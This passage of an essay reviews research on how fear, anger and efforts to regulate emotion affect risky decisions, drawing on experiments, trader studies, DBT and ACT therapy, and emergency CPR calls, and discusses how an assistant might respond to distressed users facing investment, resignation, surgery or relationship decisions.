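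In this game, that caution could only hurt them. Every bet was favourable, no single loss exceeded a dollar, and the players knew the odds, which never changed, so they had nothing to learn from losing a toss. In the Iowa task, players don't know the odds and discover that deck B is dangerous by losing $1,250. The 15 patients whose indifference to losses helped them do so well with the coin had all done badly at the Iowa task, where the same indifference hurt them because players need to learn from their losses.

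The result also doesn't suggest that people would be better off without emotions. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) report on the experiment, Baba Shiv stressed that people with this kind of brain damage typically lose their jobs and friends. Volz and Hertwig (2016) conclude that emotions are neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and that their influence is reasonable to the extent that they fit the environment.

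The investor's position could resemble either game. If the savings are spread over many companies, the investor won't need them for fifteen years, and only the price has changed, then selling after a bad week looks like refusing the next coin toss because of the last one. If most of the money is in one company that has just admitted to false accounts, the fall in price is informative, and fear may finally get the investor to act. Either investor could send the same message asking how to sell everything today.

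### Fear, anger and risk

Across many experiments, fear makes people somewhat more cautious. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 effect sizes from 9,544 participants. Some studies frightened people with films, pictures or memories, while others compared people who were more or less anxious by temperament. The studies measured either how much risk people took or how large they thought a risk was.

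Fear correlated with less risk-taking or higher estimates of risk, with an average correlation of 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. This is a Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.45, about as large as the effect of reinterpreting a situation on people's feelings. But individual results ranged from −0.52 to 0.84, and in a few studies frightened people took significantly more risks. Among studies of actual choices, the effect was stronger when people could win something real, usually money (0.31), than when they could not (0.14), but results varied widely even then.

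Wake and colleagues compared 53 results and found no reliable link between the size of the difference in fear reported by two groups and the size of the difference in how cautiously they behaved. An assistant that detected intense fear in the investor's message would therefore have little basis for concluding that the fear was influencing the decision especially strongly.

The analysis also can't show that fear makes decisions worse. It covers fear and anxiety unrelated to the risk being judged, and it measures caution, which is sometimes wise. Wake and colleagues note that research on integral fear, which arises from the decision itself, gives a more complicated picture. Someone considering breast cancer screening may fear the pain of the examination, the uncertainty or the disease itself, and these fears can combine to discourage or encourage screening.

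Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they often have opposite effects on how people judge risk. Lerner and colleagues attribute this to how each emotion leads people to interpret events. Frightened people feel uncertain and not in control, and they come to see other situations that way too. Angry people feel certain, believe that events are under human control and hold someone else responsible, so new risks look smaller to them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, researchers gave each person in a nationally representative sample of Americans one of two real news stories. One was about the threat of anthrax and was chosen to frighten readers, while the other showed people celebrating the attacks and was meant to make readers angry. People who read the anthrax story saw more risk in the world than those who read the other story, including risks unrelated to terrorism. The angry readers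 supported harsher policies against suspected terrorists.

Anger can also make people think less carefully. In other experiments, angry volunteers relied more on stereotypes than sad or neutral ones did. The employee plans to resign without another job. Anger may make months without pay seem less risky than they are, and the employee may feel too certain to check. But even if anger is distorting that estimate, the employee could be entirely right that the employer has treated them badly.

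How fear and anger affect risk-taking depends on the kind of risk. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, found the usual pattern when people bet on lotteries, with fear making them more likely than anger to avoid risk. The pattern reversed when the uncertainty came from another person's behaviour. An experiment with small payoffs is very weak evidence about a frightening relationship, but it does give an assistant a reason not to assume that a woman who is afraid of her partner is being overcautious.

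Some people tend to act rashly when they feel strong emotions, whether good or bad. *Emotion-related impulsivity and risky decision-making* (2023) examines whether they also take more risks in laboratory tasks. Across 195 effect sizes from 51 studies with 14,957 participants, the relationship was positive but very small. The standardised coefficient was 0.086, meaning that someone one standard deviation higher in the tendency would score less than a tenth of a standard deviation higher on risky decisions. The link was stronger in the Iowa Gambling Task and in choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

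People who are calm in a laboratory may behave differently after a humiliation, so laboratory studies could understate the problem. The review found some signs of this. Studies that put people under stress or gave them drugs to arouse them found significant effects, although the difference between studies with and without such arousal fell just short of statistical significance. Still, an assistant could not predict much about one user's decision from knowing that they tend to be impulsive when upset.

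### Recognising the source

When an irrelevant feeling influences a decision, people may only need to notice where it came from, rather than get rid of it. Jeremy Yip and Stéphane Côté tested this in *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker* (2013), using a measure of how well people understand the causes of emotions.

In the first experiment, which Knowledge at Wharton describes, 108 students in Toronto either prepared a speech or wrote a shopping list. Those preparing a speech had one minute and believed the researchers would film them giving it and show the film to other students. All the students then chose between a guaranteed dollar and a one-in-ten chance of ten dollars. Among the students worried about the speech, 48.3% of those with a better understanding of emotions took the gamble, compared with 16.7% of those with a poorer understanding. The difference was much smaller in the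 shopping-list group.

In the second experiment, Yip and Côté offered 132 people information about a flu vaccination clinic and presented refusing the vaccine as the riskier choice. Among people preparing a speech, 7.3% of those with a poorer understanding of emotions turned the information down, compared with 65.9% of those with a better understanding. The researchers told another group that they might feel worried because preparing a speech makes people anxious, but did not tell them to stop feeling anxious or to hide it. In that group the gap nearly vanished, with 46% and 49.8% turning the information down.

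These experiments show that anxiety changed people's choices, but not that it made the choices worse. The certain dollar and the gamble are worth the same on average. The anxious people who asked for information about flu shots may even have ended up healthier, although anxiety about a speech is a bad reason to seek a flu shot. Yip told Knowledge at Wharton that turning down the information wasn't necessarily wiser.

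Other research supports the idea that a feeling can stay while its influence fades. In an experiment by Lerner and others, leftover anger had less effect on the punishments people chose if they expected to justify their decisions to experts, though they were just as angry as the other participants. In an earlier study, the weather affected how satisfied people said they were with their lives unless an interviewer first reminded them of the weather.

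But being aware of an emotion's influence doesn't always prevent it. When researchers made people feel disgust and warned them that it might make them want to get rid of their possessions, the disgust still had that effect. Nor does emotional intelligence help with every kind of risk. *The roles of ability emotional intelligence in predicting affective decision-making* (Sambol, Suleyman and Ball, 2025) found no significant link between emotional intelligence and performance in a game in which players inflate a virtual balloon for money and lose the money if it bursts.

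Yip suggests that people ask themselves how they feel, what is causing the feeling and whether it is relevant to the decision. An assistant could ask the investor these questions, and he or she might realise that some of the alarm came from a row at home that morning and decide to postpone the sale. The daughter is already clearly afraid because of the operation, and identifying that source gives her no reason to disregard the fear.

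## What happens to decisions when people regulate their feelings

Advice to put a fear aside assumes that the person will decide better without it, which is the other half of premise 2. Psychologists test this fairly directly by upsetting people, telling some of them to regulate the emotion, and then giving everyone the same choice. Most of these experiments use reappraisal rather than suppression, and the choice is usually a bet.

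### More risk in one experiment, less in another

Heilman, Crişan and colleagues (2010), in *Emotion Regulation and Decision Making Under Risk and Uncertainty*, made volunteers feel fear or disgust. Those who reappraised the emotion took more risks in a game where players inflate a virtual balloon for money. They also did better in the early part of the Iowa Gambling Task, when players are only beginning to suspect which decks are bad. In a second study, people whose bad feelings had arisen naturally played the balloon game more cautiously, but reappraisal weakened that effect. Heilman and colleagues also discuss expressive suppression, but they report benefits only for reappraisal, which they attribute to how well it reduces the emotion.

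The Iowa result is better evidence of good decisions than the balloon result, because two of the Iowa decks are better than the others, whereas a player can do badly with the balloon by stopping too early or too late.

Morawetz, Mohr and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of emotion regulation on risk-taking and decision-related activity*, found the opposite effect on risk. They ran the same experiment twice, first with 22 people and then with 29 others in a brain scanner. Participants looked at an unpleasant or neutral picture for four seconds. For some of the unpleasant pictures, they had to look on as a detached observer, for instance by telling themselves it was only a picture. They then had three seconds to choose between an investment that paid a fixed 5% and a riskier one whose past returns they could see.

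People chose the safe investment more often after detaching themselves from unpleasant pictures than after simply looking at them. The effects were small (*d* = 0.24 and 0.16), and no group suppressed its feelings. In the scanner experiment, choices didn't differ between simply looking at unpleasant pictures and looking at neutral ones, so the shift can't have come just from removing a bad feeling. Morawetz and colleagues suspect that the effort of self-control carried over into the choice.

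The risky investments returned between 5% and 11% on average, so the safe one's expected return was never higher and usually lower. Choosing the safe investment could still be reasonable for someone who dislikes uncertainty, but people who wanted to make as much money as possible did worse after regulating their feelings.

Differences in design may explain some of the conflict. The pictures in the 2019 experiments were unrelated to the investments, and participants didn't see the result of each choice. The particular emotion probably matters too. *Emotion Regulation via Self-Distancing* (Mayiwar, 2023) reports three papers, with preregistered plans, in which looking at an emotional problem from a distance reduced the emotion's influence on risky decisions. Fear tends to make people cautious and anger tends to make them bold, so the technique should lead a frightened person to take more risk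 and an angry person to take less.

A change in risk-taking is therefore not an improvement in itself. Calling the bolder players in 2010 less fearful, or the more cautious investors in 2019 more self-controlled, doesn't show that regulation improved their decisions. A better test is whether people respond sensibly to the odds. Morawetz and colleagues cite a study in which people who habitually reappraise took more risks but reacted less to changes in the probabilities, which would be a bad combination for an investor whose odds had just changed.

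Trying to correct a bias can also reverse it. Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, which economists call the disposition effect. *When the disposition effect proves to be rational* describes an online experiment with 223 private investors, some of whom received an emotional intervention against this tendency, a rational one, or both. Those who received neither showed the usual effect, while the other three groups sold losing shares more readily than winning ones. Whether this change was an improvement depends on how the shares performed afterwards.

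### An instruction that helped women and hurt men

Flores‑Torres, Gómez‑Pérez and McRae (2022), in *Positive Cognitive Reappraisal Is Beneficial for Women’s but Not for Men’s IGT*, had 38 female and 38 male students play a long version of the Iowa task. The students drew 450 cards and saw an unpleasant picture before every six. They just looked at the pictures in half of the design, and in the other half they had to find a positive meaning, such as imagining that a child in a bloodstained shirt would soon recover completely.

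The researchers scored each block of 18 cards as the number drawn from the good decks minus the number drawn from the bad ones. A score of 0 means an even split, and 18 means every card came from a good deck.

| | Looked at the pictures | Reappraised them |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.23 | 6.67 |
| Men | 12.11 | 6.91 |

Reappraisal made both women and men feel less bad. This relief seemed to explain why the women played better, but it did not explain why the men played worse, and the reason remains unknown. Flores-Torres and colleagues suggest that following the instruction may have distracted the men from the cards. In an earlier experiment of theirs, using humour instead of reappraisal also helped women and hurt men.

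The groups were too small to justify giving men and women different advice. The study does show that an instruction can calm someone and still make their decisions worse. It did not test suppression, because the researchers redirected anyone who suppressed their feelings or distracted themselves during practice.

In *Cognitive and Emotional Predictors of Decision-Making in Adults*, Yoshimaru and Okazaki found that difficulty regulating emotions did not predict risky choices on the Iowa Gambling Task among 50 healthy adults. A sample of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

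### The investor's gamble

People often dislike losing a sum more than they like winning it, a tendency known as loss aversion. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) list professional traders, taxi drivers and capuchin monkeys among those who show it. *Prospect Theory for Online Financial Trading* found clear evidence of it in 28.5 million trades by 81,300 people. *Prosocial Gains and Losses* notes that researchers still dispute whether loss aversion holds for small and medium losses.

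In *Thinking like a trader selectively reduces individuals' loss aversion* (2009), Sokol-Hessner, Hsu and colleagues tested whether people could reduce their loss aversion on purpose. They had volunteers think like a trader, for whom no single result matters much. When they did, they became less loss-averse and their bodies reacted less to losses. The strategy was a form of reappraisal because it changed what a loss meant.

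The investor's choice shows what such a change does. Suppose that leaving the savings in the market for another year has an even chance of gaining $120 or losing $100, while selling brings neither. To value the gamble, the investor takes half of the gain and subtracts half of the loss, multiplied by how heavily losses weigh:

value = (0.5 × 120) − (weight × 0.5 × 100)

If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the value is 60 − 100 = −40, and the investor sells. If the weight on losses falls to 1.1, the value is 60 − 55 = +5, and the investor stays invested. The decision changes at a weight of 1.2.

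A household might have $100 set aside for a bill due at the end of the year. If it loses the money, it pays the bill late and owes a $50 penalty, so the loss costs it $150.

| Weight on losses | Investor who can absorb the loss | Household with the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 − 100 = −40 | 60 − 150 = −90 |
| 1.1 | 60 − 55 = +5 | 60 − 82.50 = −22.50 |
| 1 (no loss aversion) | 60 − 50 = +10 | 60 − 75 = −15 |

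The household should refuse the gamble whatever weight it gives to losses, even if it has no loss aversion. If an assistant calmed its members until the $100 looked like only $100, they would accept a gamble that costs them $15 on average. Their fear was leading them to the right answer, perhaps without anyone having worked out the penalty.

Even for the investor, a lower weight on losses is not automatically better. After a month of calm thought, some people would still say that losing $100 is twice as bad for them as gaining $100 is good, so selling fits what they value. The case for changing the weight is stronger if it was 1.1 last month and rose to 2 during this week's panic.

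### Taking the years together

The trader's perspective also includes judging many choices as a group, which is separate from calming down. Suppose the investor faces the same gamble every year for fifteen years, with the same amounts at stake and each year independent of the others. The investor ends up behind only if six or fewer of those years are good. The chance of that is about 30%, compared with a 50% chance of losing in a single year.

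Across all possible fifteen-year totals, the average gain is about $256, counting every overall loss as zero, and the average loss is about $106, counting every overall gain as zero. With losses weighted by 2, the fifteen years together are worth 256 − 212 = +44, even though each year judged alone is worth −40. The investor dislikes losses as much as before but now has a reason to stay invested. Real markets are more complicated, but the effect of grouping does not depend on these particular numbers.

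There is good evidence that grouping decisions together changes what people choose. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated seven well-known studies of this effect with 896 Americans and reproduced six of the results. Their study was a Registered Report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. Reeck and LaBar (2024), in *Reining in regret*, told people to treat a series of decisions either individually or as a portfolio, and concluded that this kind of regulation also changes regret.

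So thinking like a trader may work partly by reducing fear and partly by correcting the investor's calculation. An assistant can help with the calculation without mentioning the investor's feelings or trying to reduce the fear. For example, it can give the investor a wider view by asking, "You need this money in fifteen years, so how has a mix like yours done over periods that long?"

### What researchers know about suppression

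Much less research links suppression to choices. In *Emotion Regulation and Behavior in an Individual Decision Trading Experiment* (2015), Hariharan, Adam and colleagues had people trade stocks that differed in value and in their chance of rising. They recorded the traders' sweating and heart rate and gave them questionnaires on how they regulated their emotions.

People who suppressed their emotions were more aroused than people who reappraised them. Among reappraisers, arousal also had more influence on whether they made the choice with the best average payoff, especially after a loss. Suppression did not change arousal's influence on that choice. Hariharan and colleagues conclude that reappraisal could help train investors. But people reported their own strategies, so those who suppress may differ from those who reappraise in other ways, and telling a suppressor to reappraise might not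 produce the same result.

*Heightened aversion to risk and loss in depressed patients* found that depressed patients who suppressed their emotions more were also more loss-averse. It cites a study of a card game in which reappraisal was associated with more risk-taking and suppression with less. If suppression causes this caution, telling a frightened investor to suppress the fear could make selling more likely. But the finding in patients is a correlation, so their loss aversion could equally have led them to suppress.

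In the puzzle experiment by Zhao and colleagues, students who suppressed their feelings felt somewhat better than those who just read the upsetting sentences, and those who reappraised felt better still. But each puzzle had one correct answer and involved no risk, so the experiment can't establish how suppression affects a choice.

None of these studies found that suppressing an emotion improved a decision, partly because few of them tested it, so the evidence doesn't rule out a benefit. But an assistant needs a reason to expect a benefit before it urges suppression, and good results for reappraisal aren't such a reason.

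### People who trade for a living

Professional traders face real losses, often several in a day. For *Thinking, feeling and deciding* (2010), Fenton-O'Creevy, Soane and colleagues interviewed 118 traders and ten senior managers at four investment banks in the City of London. The banks kept trading results confidential, so the researchers judged performance by pay, much of which came from bonuses. They compared 18 inexperienced traders and 15 highly experienced ones, all earning less than £300,000, with 38 who earned more than £500,000.

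The lower-paid experienced traders mostly avoided upsetting situations or tried to control their feelings once they had them. One said, "I try and keep my emotions under tight control." The top earners more often changed what they paid attention to or how they saw a loss, for example by reminding themselves that one big loss doesn't destroy anyone. They also put up with unpleasant feelings when they had a reason to keep a position. When they had a hunch, they asked where it came from and checked it against other evidence. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues argue that someone who tries to suppress all feeling may lose useful signals along with distracting ones.

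This fits the laboratory findings, but the direction of causation is uncertain. Staying calm about a loss is easier for someone who earns half a million pounds a year. One top earner described holding on while the trading desk's losses approached $100 million, until the trades made money the following year. A trader who stayed just as calm about trades that never recovered might no longer have been at the bank to be interviewed.

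Traders also calm one another. One trader had lost $1 million in the first ten days of a year and expected to be fired when the boss suggested lunch. Instead, the boss said that colleagues still thought well of the trader and added, "whatever you do don't stop trading". The trader remembered this urging as a great relief. But the boss knew the trader's record, was answerable for the losses and could promise that the job was safe. An assistant that tells the investor not to sell has none of these advantages.

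Two other studies took physiological measurements from traders. For *Emotion regulation and trader expertise* (2012), Fenton-O'Creevy, Lins and colleagues used heart sensors to record 141 usable days of trading by 28 traders in London and Copenhagen. They measured rapid variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to be higher when people are regulating their emotions well. It was higher in more experienced traders and lower when markets were volatile. The improvement seems slow, since a difference of one standard deviation corresponded to about 15 years of experience. Experienced traders may also have higher readings because traders who regulate poorly leave. The study contains no direct evidence about the quality of anyone's decisions.

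In *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues tested how well traders could sense their own heartbeats. Traders averaged 78.2 on the test, compared with 66.9 for 48 students, according to Cambridge Judge Business School (2016), and the traders who scored higher also made more profit. All the traders were men, and there were only 18 of them, according to World Finance's *Stock markets run on ‘gut feeling’*, so chance could have played a large part. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that good traders shut out what their bodies are doing.

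### What the investor needs to work out

Fear is distorting the investor's decision if it leads them to give one bad week too much weight in a fifteen-year plan. Whether it does depends on facts the investor can't learn by calming down. An economic slump can lower share prices and put people out of work at the same time. If the investor's employer is about to cut staff and the investor has no other savings, they may need the retirement money to pay next winter's mortgage. The investor is then in the same position as the household, and selling at least some of the shares could be wise.

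After selling, the investor must also decide when to buy back. Suppose the investor sells 100 shares at $80 each and feels safe enough to return only when the price reaches $90. The $8,000 then buys about 89 shares, 11% fewer than before the sale, ignoring tax and fees. If the price falls to $70 first and the investor buys then, the same money buys about 114. No investor can know which will happen, but a calm one may be more likely to notice that they have no plan for buying back.

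The fear also contains information about the investor. Someone who wants to sell everything after every bad week probably owns more shares than they can tolerate, even if average returns alone favour owning that many. They might do better with a safer mix that they can hold through the next fall. If they suppress the fear and change nothing, the problem will return when prices next drop.

An assistant can therefore ask when the investor will need the money, what else they could live on, how much is in any one company, and what has changed apart from the price. It can point out that they could sell only part of their investments. If the answers suggest that the money is well spread and safe to leave invested, it can say so and explain why. The investor can follow this while still afraid. If the fear is too strong for that, the evidence for reappraisal is better than the evidence for suppression,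 though the reappraisal experiments lasted minutes and involved much smaller sums.

### From gambles to resignations, surgery and divorce

Participants in Morawetz's experiments could win at most €21 or lose €4 on top of their fee. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge report that loss aversion is generally higher when the stakes are large and people choose only once, and that experience reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. Regulation might therefore matter more in a real crisis than in the laboratory, or it might fail because the emotion is too strong, and we can't tell which from experiments with such small bets.

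A few studies look at choices other than gambles. *Emotional Eating Under Negative Affect*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which people in a bad mood gave less weight to health when choosing food. *The role of the ventral striatum*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, found that people who habitually reappraise are less inclined to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. That choice is closer to the employee's, since resigning at midnight brings immediate satisfaction and then months without pay. But the study measured everyone only once, so it can't show that reappraisal made them more patient.

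The investor's decision is the most like a laboratory gamble, because it involves money, rough probabilities and many years over which gains can make up for losses. The employee's decision is less like one, because the employee can estimate pay and the chance of finding another job, but there is no agreed way to include the value of no longer working for people who passed them over.

Grouping choices doesn't help the daughter. A surgeon who performs the operation 200 times a year can think about average results, and the daughter should know the survival rate. But she has one father, and a good result for another family won't make up for losing him.

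In a divorce, the feelings are part of what the person is deciding about. Years of dreading a spouse's return home are evidence about the marriage, unlike disgust at a photograph, which has no bearing on an investment. Taking a wider view may not calm the person. If the woman who is afraid of her partner considers the past two years as a whole, and not just last night, she may see a pattern that makes her more afraid. Telling her to think like a trader could badly mislead her, because good weeks don't cancel out violent ones as gains cancel out losses.

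## What therapists and emergency professions teach

Therapists and emergency workers advise people whose next act may end a life. If suppressing a feeling helped at such moments, some of them would probably teach it. Therapy comes closest to teaching suppression in dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which the psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for people who repeatedly harmed themselves or attempted suicide. Many of them had borderline personality disorder, which involves intense, fast-changing emotions.

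### Getting through a crisis

DBT's best-known crisis skill is STOP, which stands for stop, take a step back, observe and proceed mindfully. *DBT Skills Training Manual* (Linehan, 2015) presents it as a way to avoid acting on impulse. In the Texas Juvenile Justice Department's handout *DBT STOP* (2025), the first step includes acknowledging the strong emotion. The person then takes a break, notices what is going on inside and around them, and considers their options.

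The employee with the midnight resignation email could use STOP by moving away from the keyboard, noticing their fury, and asking what sending the email would achieve. They would still be furious. STOP mostly delays acting on a feeling, while asking the person to pay some attention to it.

STOP belongs to a group of skills that Linehan calls distress tolerance, which are meant to get someone through a crisis without making it worse. In Linehan's example, a person whose rent money has been stolen faces eviction, then runs into an old dealer who offers free drugs. The drugs would end the distress for an evening but leave the person worse off. Instead, the person might weigh the consequences of giving in, exercise hard, slow their breathing or find a distraction. Linehan writes that these skills are "not designed to be emotion regulation strategies", though they may calm people.

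Two of the crisis skills come close to suppression. "Pushing away" means mentally leaving a painful situation for a while, and "adaptive denial", a skill for people with addictions, means shutting out an urge when it hits. But adaptive denial blocks an urge to do something the person has already decided to give up, whereas the investor hasn't yet worked out whether selling is a mistake. Linehan also restricts all the crisis skills to short emergencies, because people who use them against every unwanted emotion never solve the problems behind it.

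Patients describe other limits. In *How do patients with borderline personality disorder experience Distress Tolerance Skills*, ten of the people interviewed (42%) said the skills can do harm if misapplied. One warned that pressing a cool pack on too hard could cause freezer burn. In *Overcoming Barriers to Skills Training in Borderline Personality Disorder*, 26 people described losing control in ways that kept them from using the skills they had learned. One who had completed DBT said, "my head gets sort of shut in". A user who has never practised a skill is unlikely to do better with typed instructions during a crisis.

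### Checking whether the feeling fits

DBT also teaches people to change some emotions, but only after they have checked the facts. *Emotion Regulation Worksheet 5*, a copy of Linehan's exercise, has the person write down the threat they are assuming, list other possible outcomes, and plan how to cope with the worst one. The person then rates from 0 to 5 how sure they are that the emotion, its strength and its duration fit the facts. According to Choosing Therapy's *Check the Facts DBT Worksheet* (2025), fear fits the facts when there is a threat to one's life, safety, health, wellbeing or reputation.

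According to *Check the Facts*, an online guide to the exercise, a person whose emotion fits the facts should work on the situation. If the emotion doesn't fit, or is too intense, they can try opposite action, which means doing the reverse of what the emotion makes them want to do.

For anger, the Texas Juvenile Justice Department's *Opposite Action* (2025) recommends loosening the hands, leaning back and half-smiling. The person is trying to change the emotion rather than conceal it, though to an onlooker this might look like expressive suppression. It is doubtful that relaxing the face changes the emotion, since Gross's students hid their disgust without feeling less of it. Opposite action seems more promising when it changes what a person does or thinks next. In a case report, *Applying Dialectical Behavior Therapy as a Transdiagnostic Treatment*, a patient who was angry with her parents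 practised putting herself in their place instead of insulting them, which is close to reappraisal.

Choosing Therapy's *Opposite Action Examples* (2025) warns against using the technique where the action would cause harm. That rules it out for the woman who is afraid of her partner if he is dangerous, because her fear urges her to escape and the opposite action would be to stay. Her fear would fit the facts, and she would need a safety plan.

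DBT doesn't treat every fear as accurate, though. Linehan's handout in the *2026 Emotion Regulation class workbook* lists beliefs people hold when they mistake emotions for facts, including "If I'm afraid, there must be danger" and "I love him, so he must be OK". An assistant that helped this woman question only her fear would not address the second mistake, which could be far more dangerous to her.

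DBT recommends making decisions in "wise mind", which *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* describes as a balance between intuition and facts. Someone deciding this way still takes the emotion into account. According to *Psychedelics and Psychotherapy*, DBT teachers also tell people that nobody has total control over their emotions, so telling someone to "stop being afraid" demands control they don't have.

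### Trials of the therapies

Good evidence supports DBT. In a trial Linehan's team published in 2006, 101 women with borderline personality disorder and recent suicidal or self-injuring behaviour received a year of either DBT or treatment by therapists whom local colleagues regarded as experts. Over that year and the next, 23% of the women in DBT attempted suicide, compared with 46% of the others. In a later trial with 99 women, Linehan's team compared the full therapy with versions that left out either the skills training or the individual sessions. Suicide attempts fell about equally in all three groups, but women who learned the skills improved more in self-injury and depression during treatment.

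These trials tested a year of therapy with trained staff and repeated practice, so they can't show how a single message containing the STOP steps would affect a stranger.

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which Steven Hayes and colleagues began developing in the 1980s, opposes suppression more openly. Its therapists believe that struggling to avoid unpleasant feelings, which they call experiential avoidance, causes much psychological trouble. Suppose someone fears panicking on trains and stops taking them. The relief is immediate, so they avoid the next journey too, and eventually turn down a job in another town. They never find out that they could have sat through the panic. An ACT therapist would help them notice "I'm having the thought that I will panic" and board the train anyway, because the job matters to them.

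In 2015, A-Tjak and colleagues pooled 39 randomised trials of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), with 1,821 patients in total. ACT did better than control conditions by 0.57 standard deviations, a medium effect, but did not differ significantly from established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. So acceptance is a workable alternative to fighting a feeling, but the trials give no reason to think it is the only one.

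CBT does try to change feelings, by changing the thoughts and habits that sustain them. *Linking Cognitive Reappraisal and Expressive Suppression to Mindfulness* (Zhou, Wu and Xu, 2023) calls reappraisal CBT's primary strategy. A CBT therapist might ask the investor what evidence there is that prices will keep falling. For phobias, therapists use exposure, in which someone afraid of dogs, for example, gradually spends more time near them and learns that nothing terrible happens. The patient has to be willing to feel afraid for this to work, so telling them to suppress the fear would undermine the treatment.

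### A caller who must start resuscitation

When a person's heart stops at home, whoever finds them may have to start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), pressing hard and fast on the chest to keep the blood moving. Emergency call handlers explain how over the phone. Each minute without CPR lowers the chance of survival by an estimated 10%, and the American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* set a benchmark of 150 seconds from the call to the first compression. If it is ever right to tell someone to put a feeling aside, it should be right during such a call.

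Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 emergency call handlers in the United Kingdom for *All sorts of colours of emotions*, and nearly all named callers' strong emotions as a barrier. One remembered counting out chest compressions while hearing nothing but screaming at the other end.

The evidence from recorded calls is less consistent. *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* (Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) analysed 200 calls in Scotland. *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state* (Tuffley, Folke and colleagues, 2023) analysed 655 in Denmark, and *Impact of the caller's emotional state and cooperation on out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Chien, Chien and colleagues, 2019) analysed 367 in Taiwan. The table gives median times.

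| Study | Emotional callers | Interval | Emotional callers' time | Other callers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquharson and colleagues, Scotland | Upset | Instruction to patient lying flat | 65 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Farquharson and colleagues, Scotland | Angry | Instruction to first compression | 100 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Tuffley and colleagues, Denmark | Emotionally stressed | Time to first compression | 164 seconds | 146 seconds (difference not significant) |
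| Chien and colleagues, Taiwan | Highly emotional and uncooperative | Time to first compression | 122 seconds | 170 seconds |

In Scotland, emergency callers who worried that they couldn't physically lay the patient flat took 101 seconds to do it, compared with 26 seconds for those without that worry. Panic did not slow callers significantly. A call handler who addresses callers' doubts about managing the task ("roll him towards you, that's enough") may therefore save more time than one who addresses their distress.

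The emotionally stressed Danish callers started compressions about as often as the rest (76.8% and 73.9%), although 38% of the stressed callers were screaming. But the call handlers also encouraged them more, which may have made up for the stress, and a third of the calmer callers were health professionals. The fast time in Taiwan is also misleading, because the highly emotional group had only 31 callers, and only 54.2% of them received CPR instructions, compared with 85.9% of the cooperative callers. Extreme distress can prevent CPR, even if many distressed people manage it.

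A caller's distress can also help the call handler. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a review of such studies, found that callers' emotion can signal how ill the patient is, and that a calm caller can falsely reassure the handler. A caller who suppressed all signs of fear might therefore get help more slowly.

Call handlers use a technique called repetitive persistence to reach a caller who is out of control. In *Repetitive Persistence*, Darata (2021) explains that the handler asks for an action, adds a reason the caller will care about, and repeats both in exactly the same words and tone. Any change in wording could sound like uncertainty. Darata's example, "Bob, I need you to listen very carefully so we can help your ..." doesn't mention Bob's feelings.

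Call handlers press hard for the action itself. In an article by Audrey Fraizer, Kupas, an advocate of "assertive" instructions, describes the change in attitude as "We're no longer taking 'no' for an answer." *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Imbriaco, Galazzi and colleagues, 2025) describes an Australian study of how call handlers introduced CPR. When call handlers spoke of what was going to happen, 97% of callers agreed to do it. When they said the caller needed to or had to, 84% agreed, and when they asked whether the caller wanted to, 43% did. Call handlers may have asked more tentatively when callers already sounded reluctant, so the wording probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

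Training dispatchers in persuasion may improve results. *Dispatchers trained in persuasive communication techniques* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared 640 cardiac arrests before an eight-hour course in Taichung, Taiwan, with 580 after it. The median time to the first compression fell from 168 to 151 seconds. The share of patients whose circulation returned rose from 20.9% to 31.0%, and the share with a good neurological outcome from 2.8% to 5.3%. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the earlier period included Taiwan's first large Covid-19 outbreak, so the course may explain only part of the improvement. A gain of 17 seconds also seems small for such a large difference in outcomes.

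When emergency call handlers urge or even order callers to do something, they are directing the callers' actions, not their emotions. Farquharson's team recommends encouraging callers to act despite being upset. A call handler can shout "push hard and don't stop" at a sobbing caller, who can continue chest compressions while still sobbing.

The pressure is easy to justify because unneeded compressions rarely cause injury. In a Singapore study that Imbriaco and colleagues include, 40% of suspected cardiac arrests turned out to be something else, and callers were still told to give compressions in about half of those cases. In 100 suspected arrests, about 21 people would get compressions they didn't need. The American Heart Association puts the injury rate in such patients at one in 50, with all the injuries to the chest wall, so the 100 calls would produce fewer than one injury. Without CPR,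 many of the other 60 patients would lose their chance of surviving.

### Pilots, surgeons and soldiers

Pilots learn to "aviate, navigate, communicate". They keep the aircraft flying first, then decide where to go, then tell others about the problem. For some emergencies they memorise the first actions and rehearse them in simulators, so they don't have to work them out while frightened.

Some training also addresses the fright. In 2020 Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested a routine called COOL (calm down, observe, outline, lead) in a flight simulator. Pilots who had learned it made better decisions after a startling event, but did worse at the actions they had to take immediately. A pilot whose aircraft is already banking steeply should level the wings before taking a calming breath.

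A surgeon who tears a blood vessel presses on the bleeding, calls for help and plans the repair while the pressure holds. The surgeon may also keep a steady voice, even without feeling calm, so that the team can follow instructions. This is expressive suppression, and it is sensible here because frightened colleagues could make the emergency worse.

The US Army has a procedure called iCOVER for soldiers who freeze or panic in combat. A comrade identifies the problem, connects with the soldier by voice and touch, and shows commitment by saying "I'm here with you". The comrade then asks simple factual questions, explains what has happened and what comes next, and requests an action, such as covering a doorway. As on the emergency call, the comrade gives the soldier a task without telling them what to feel.

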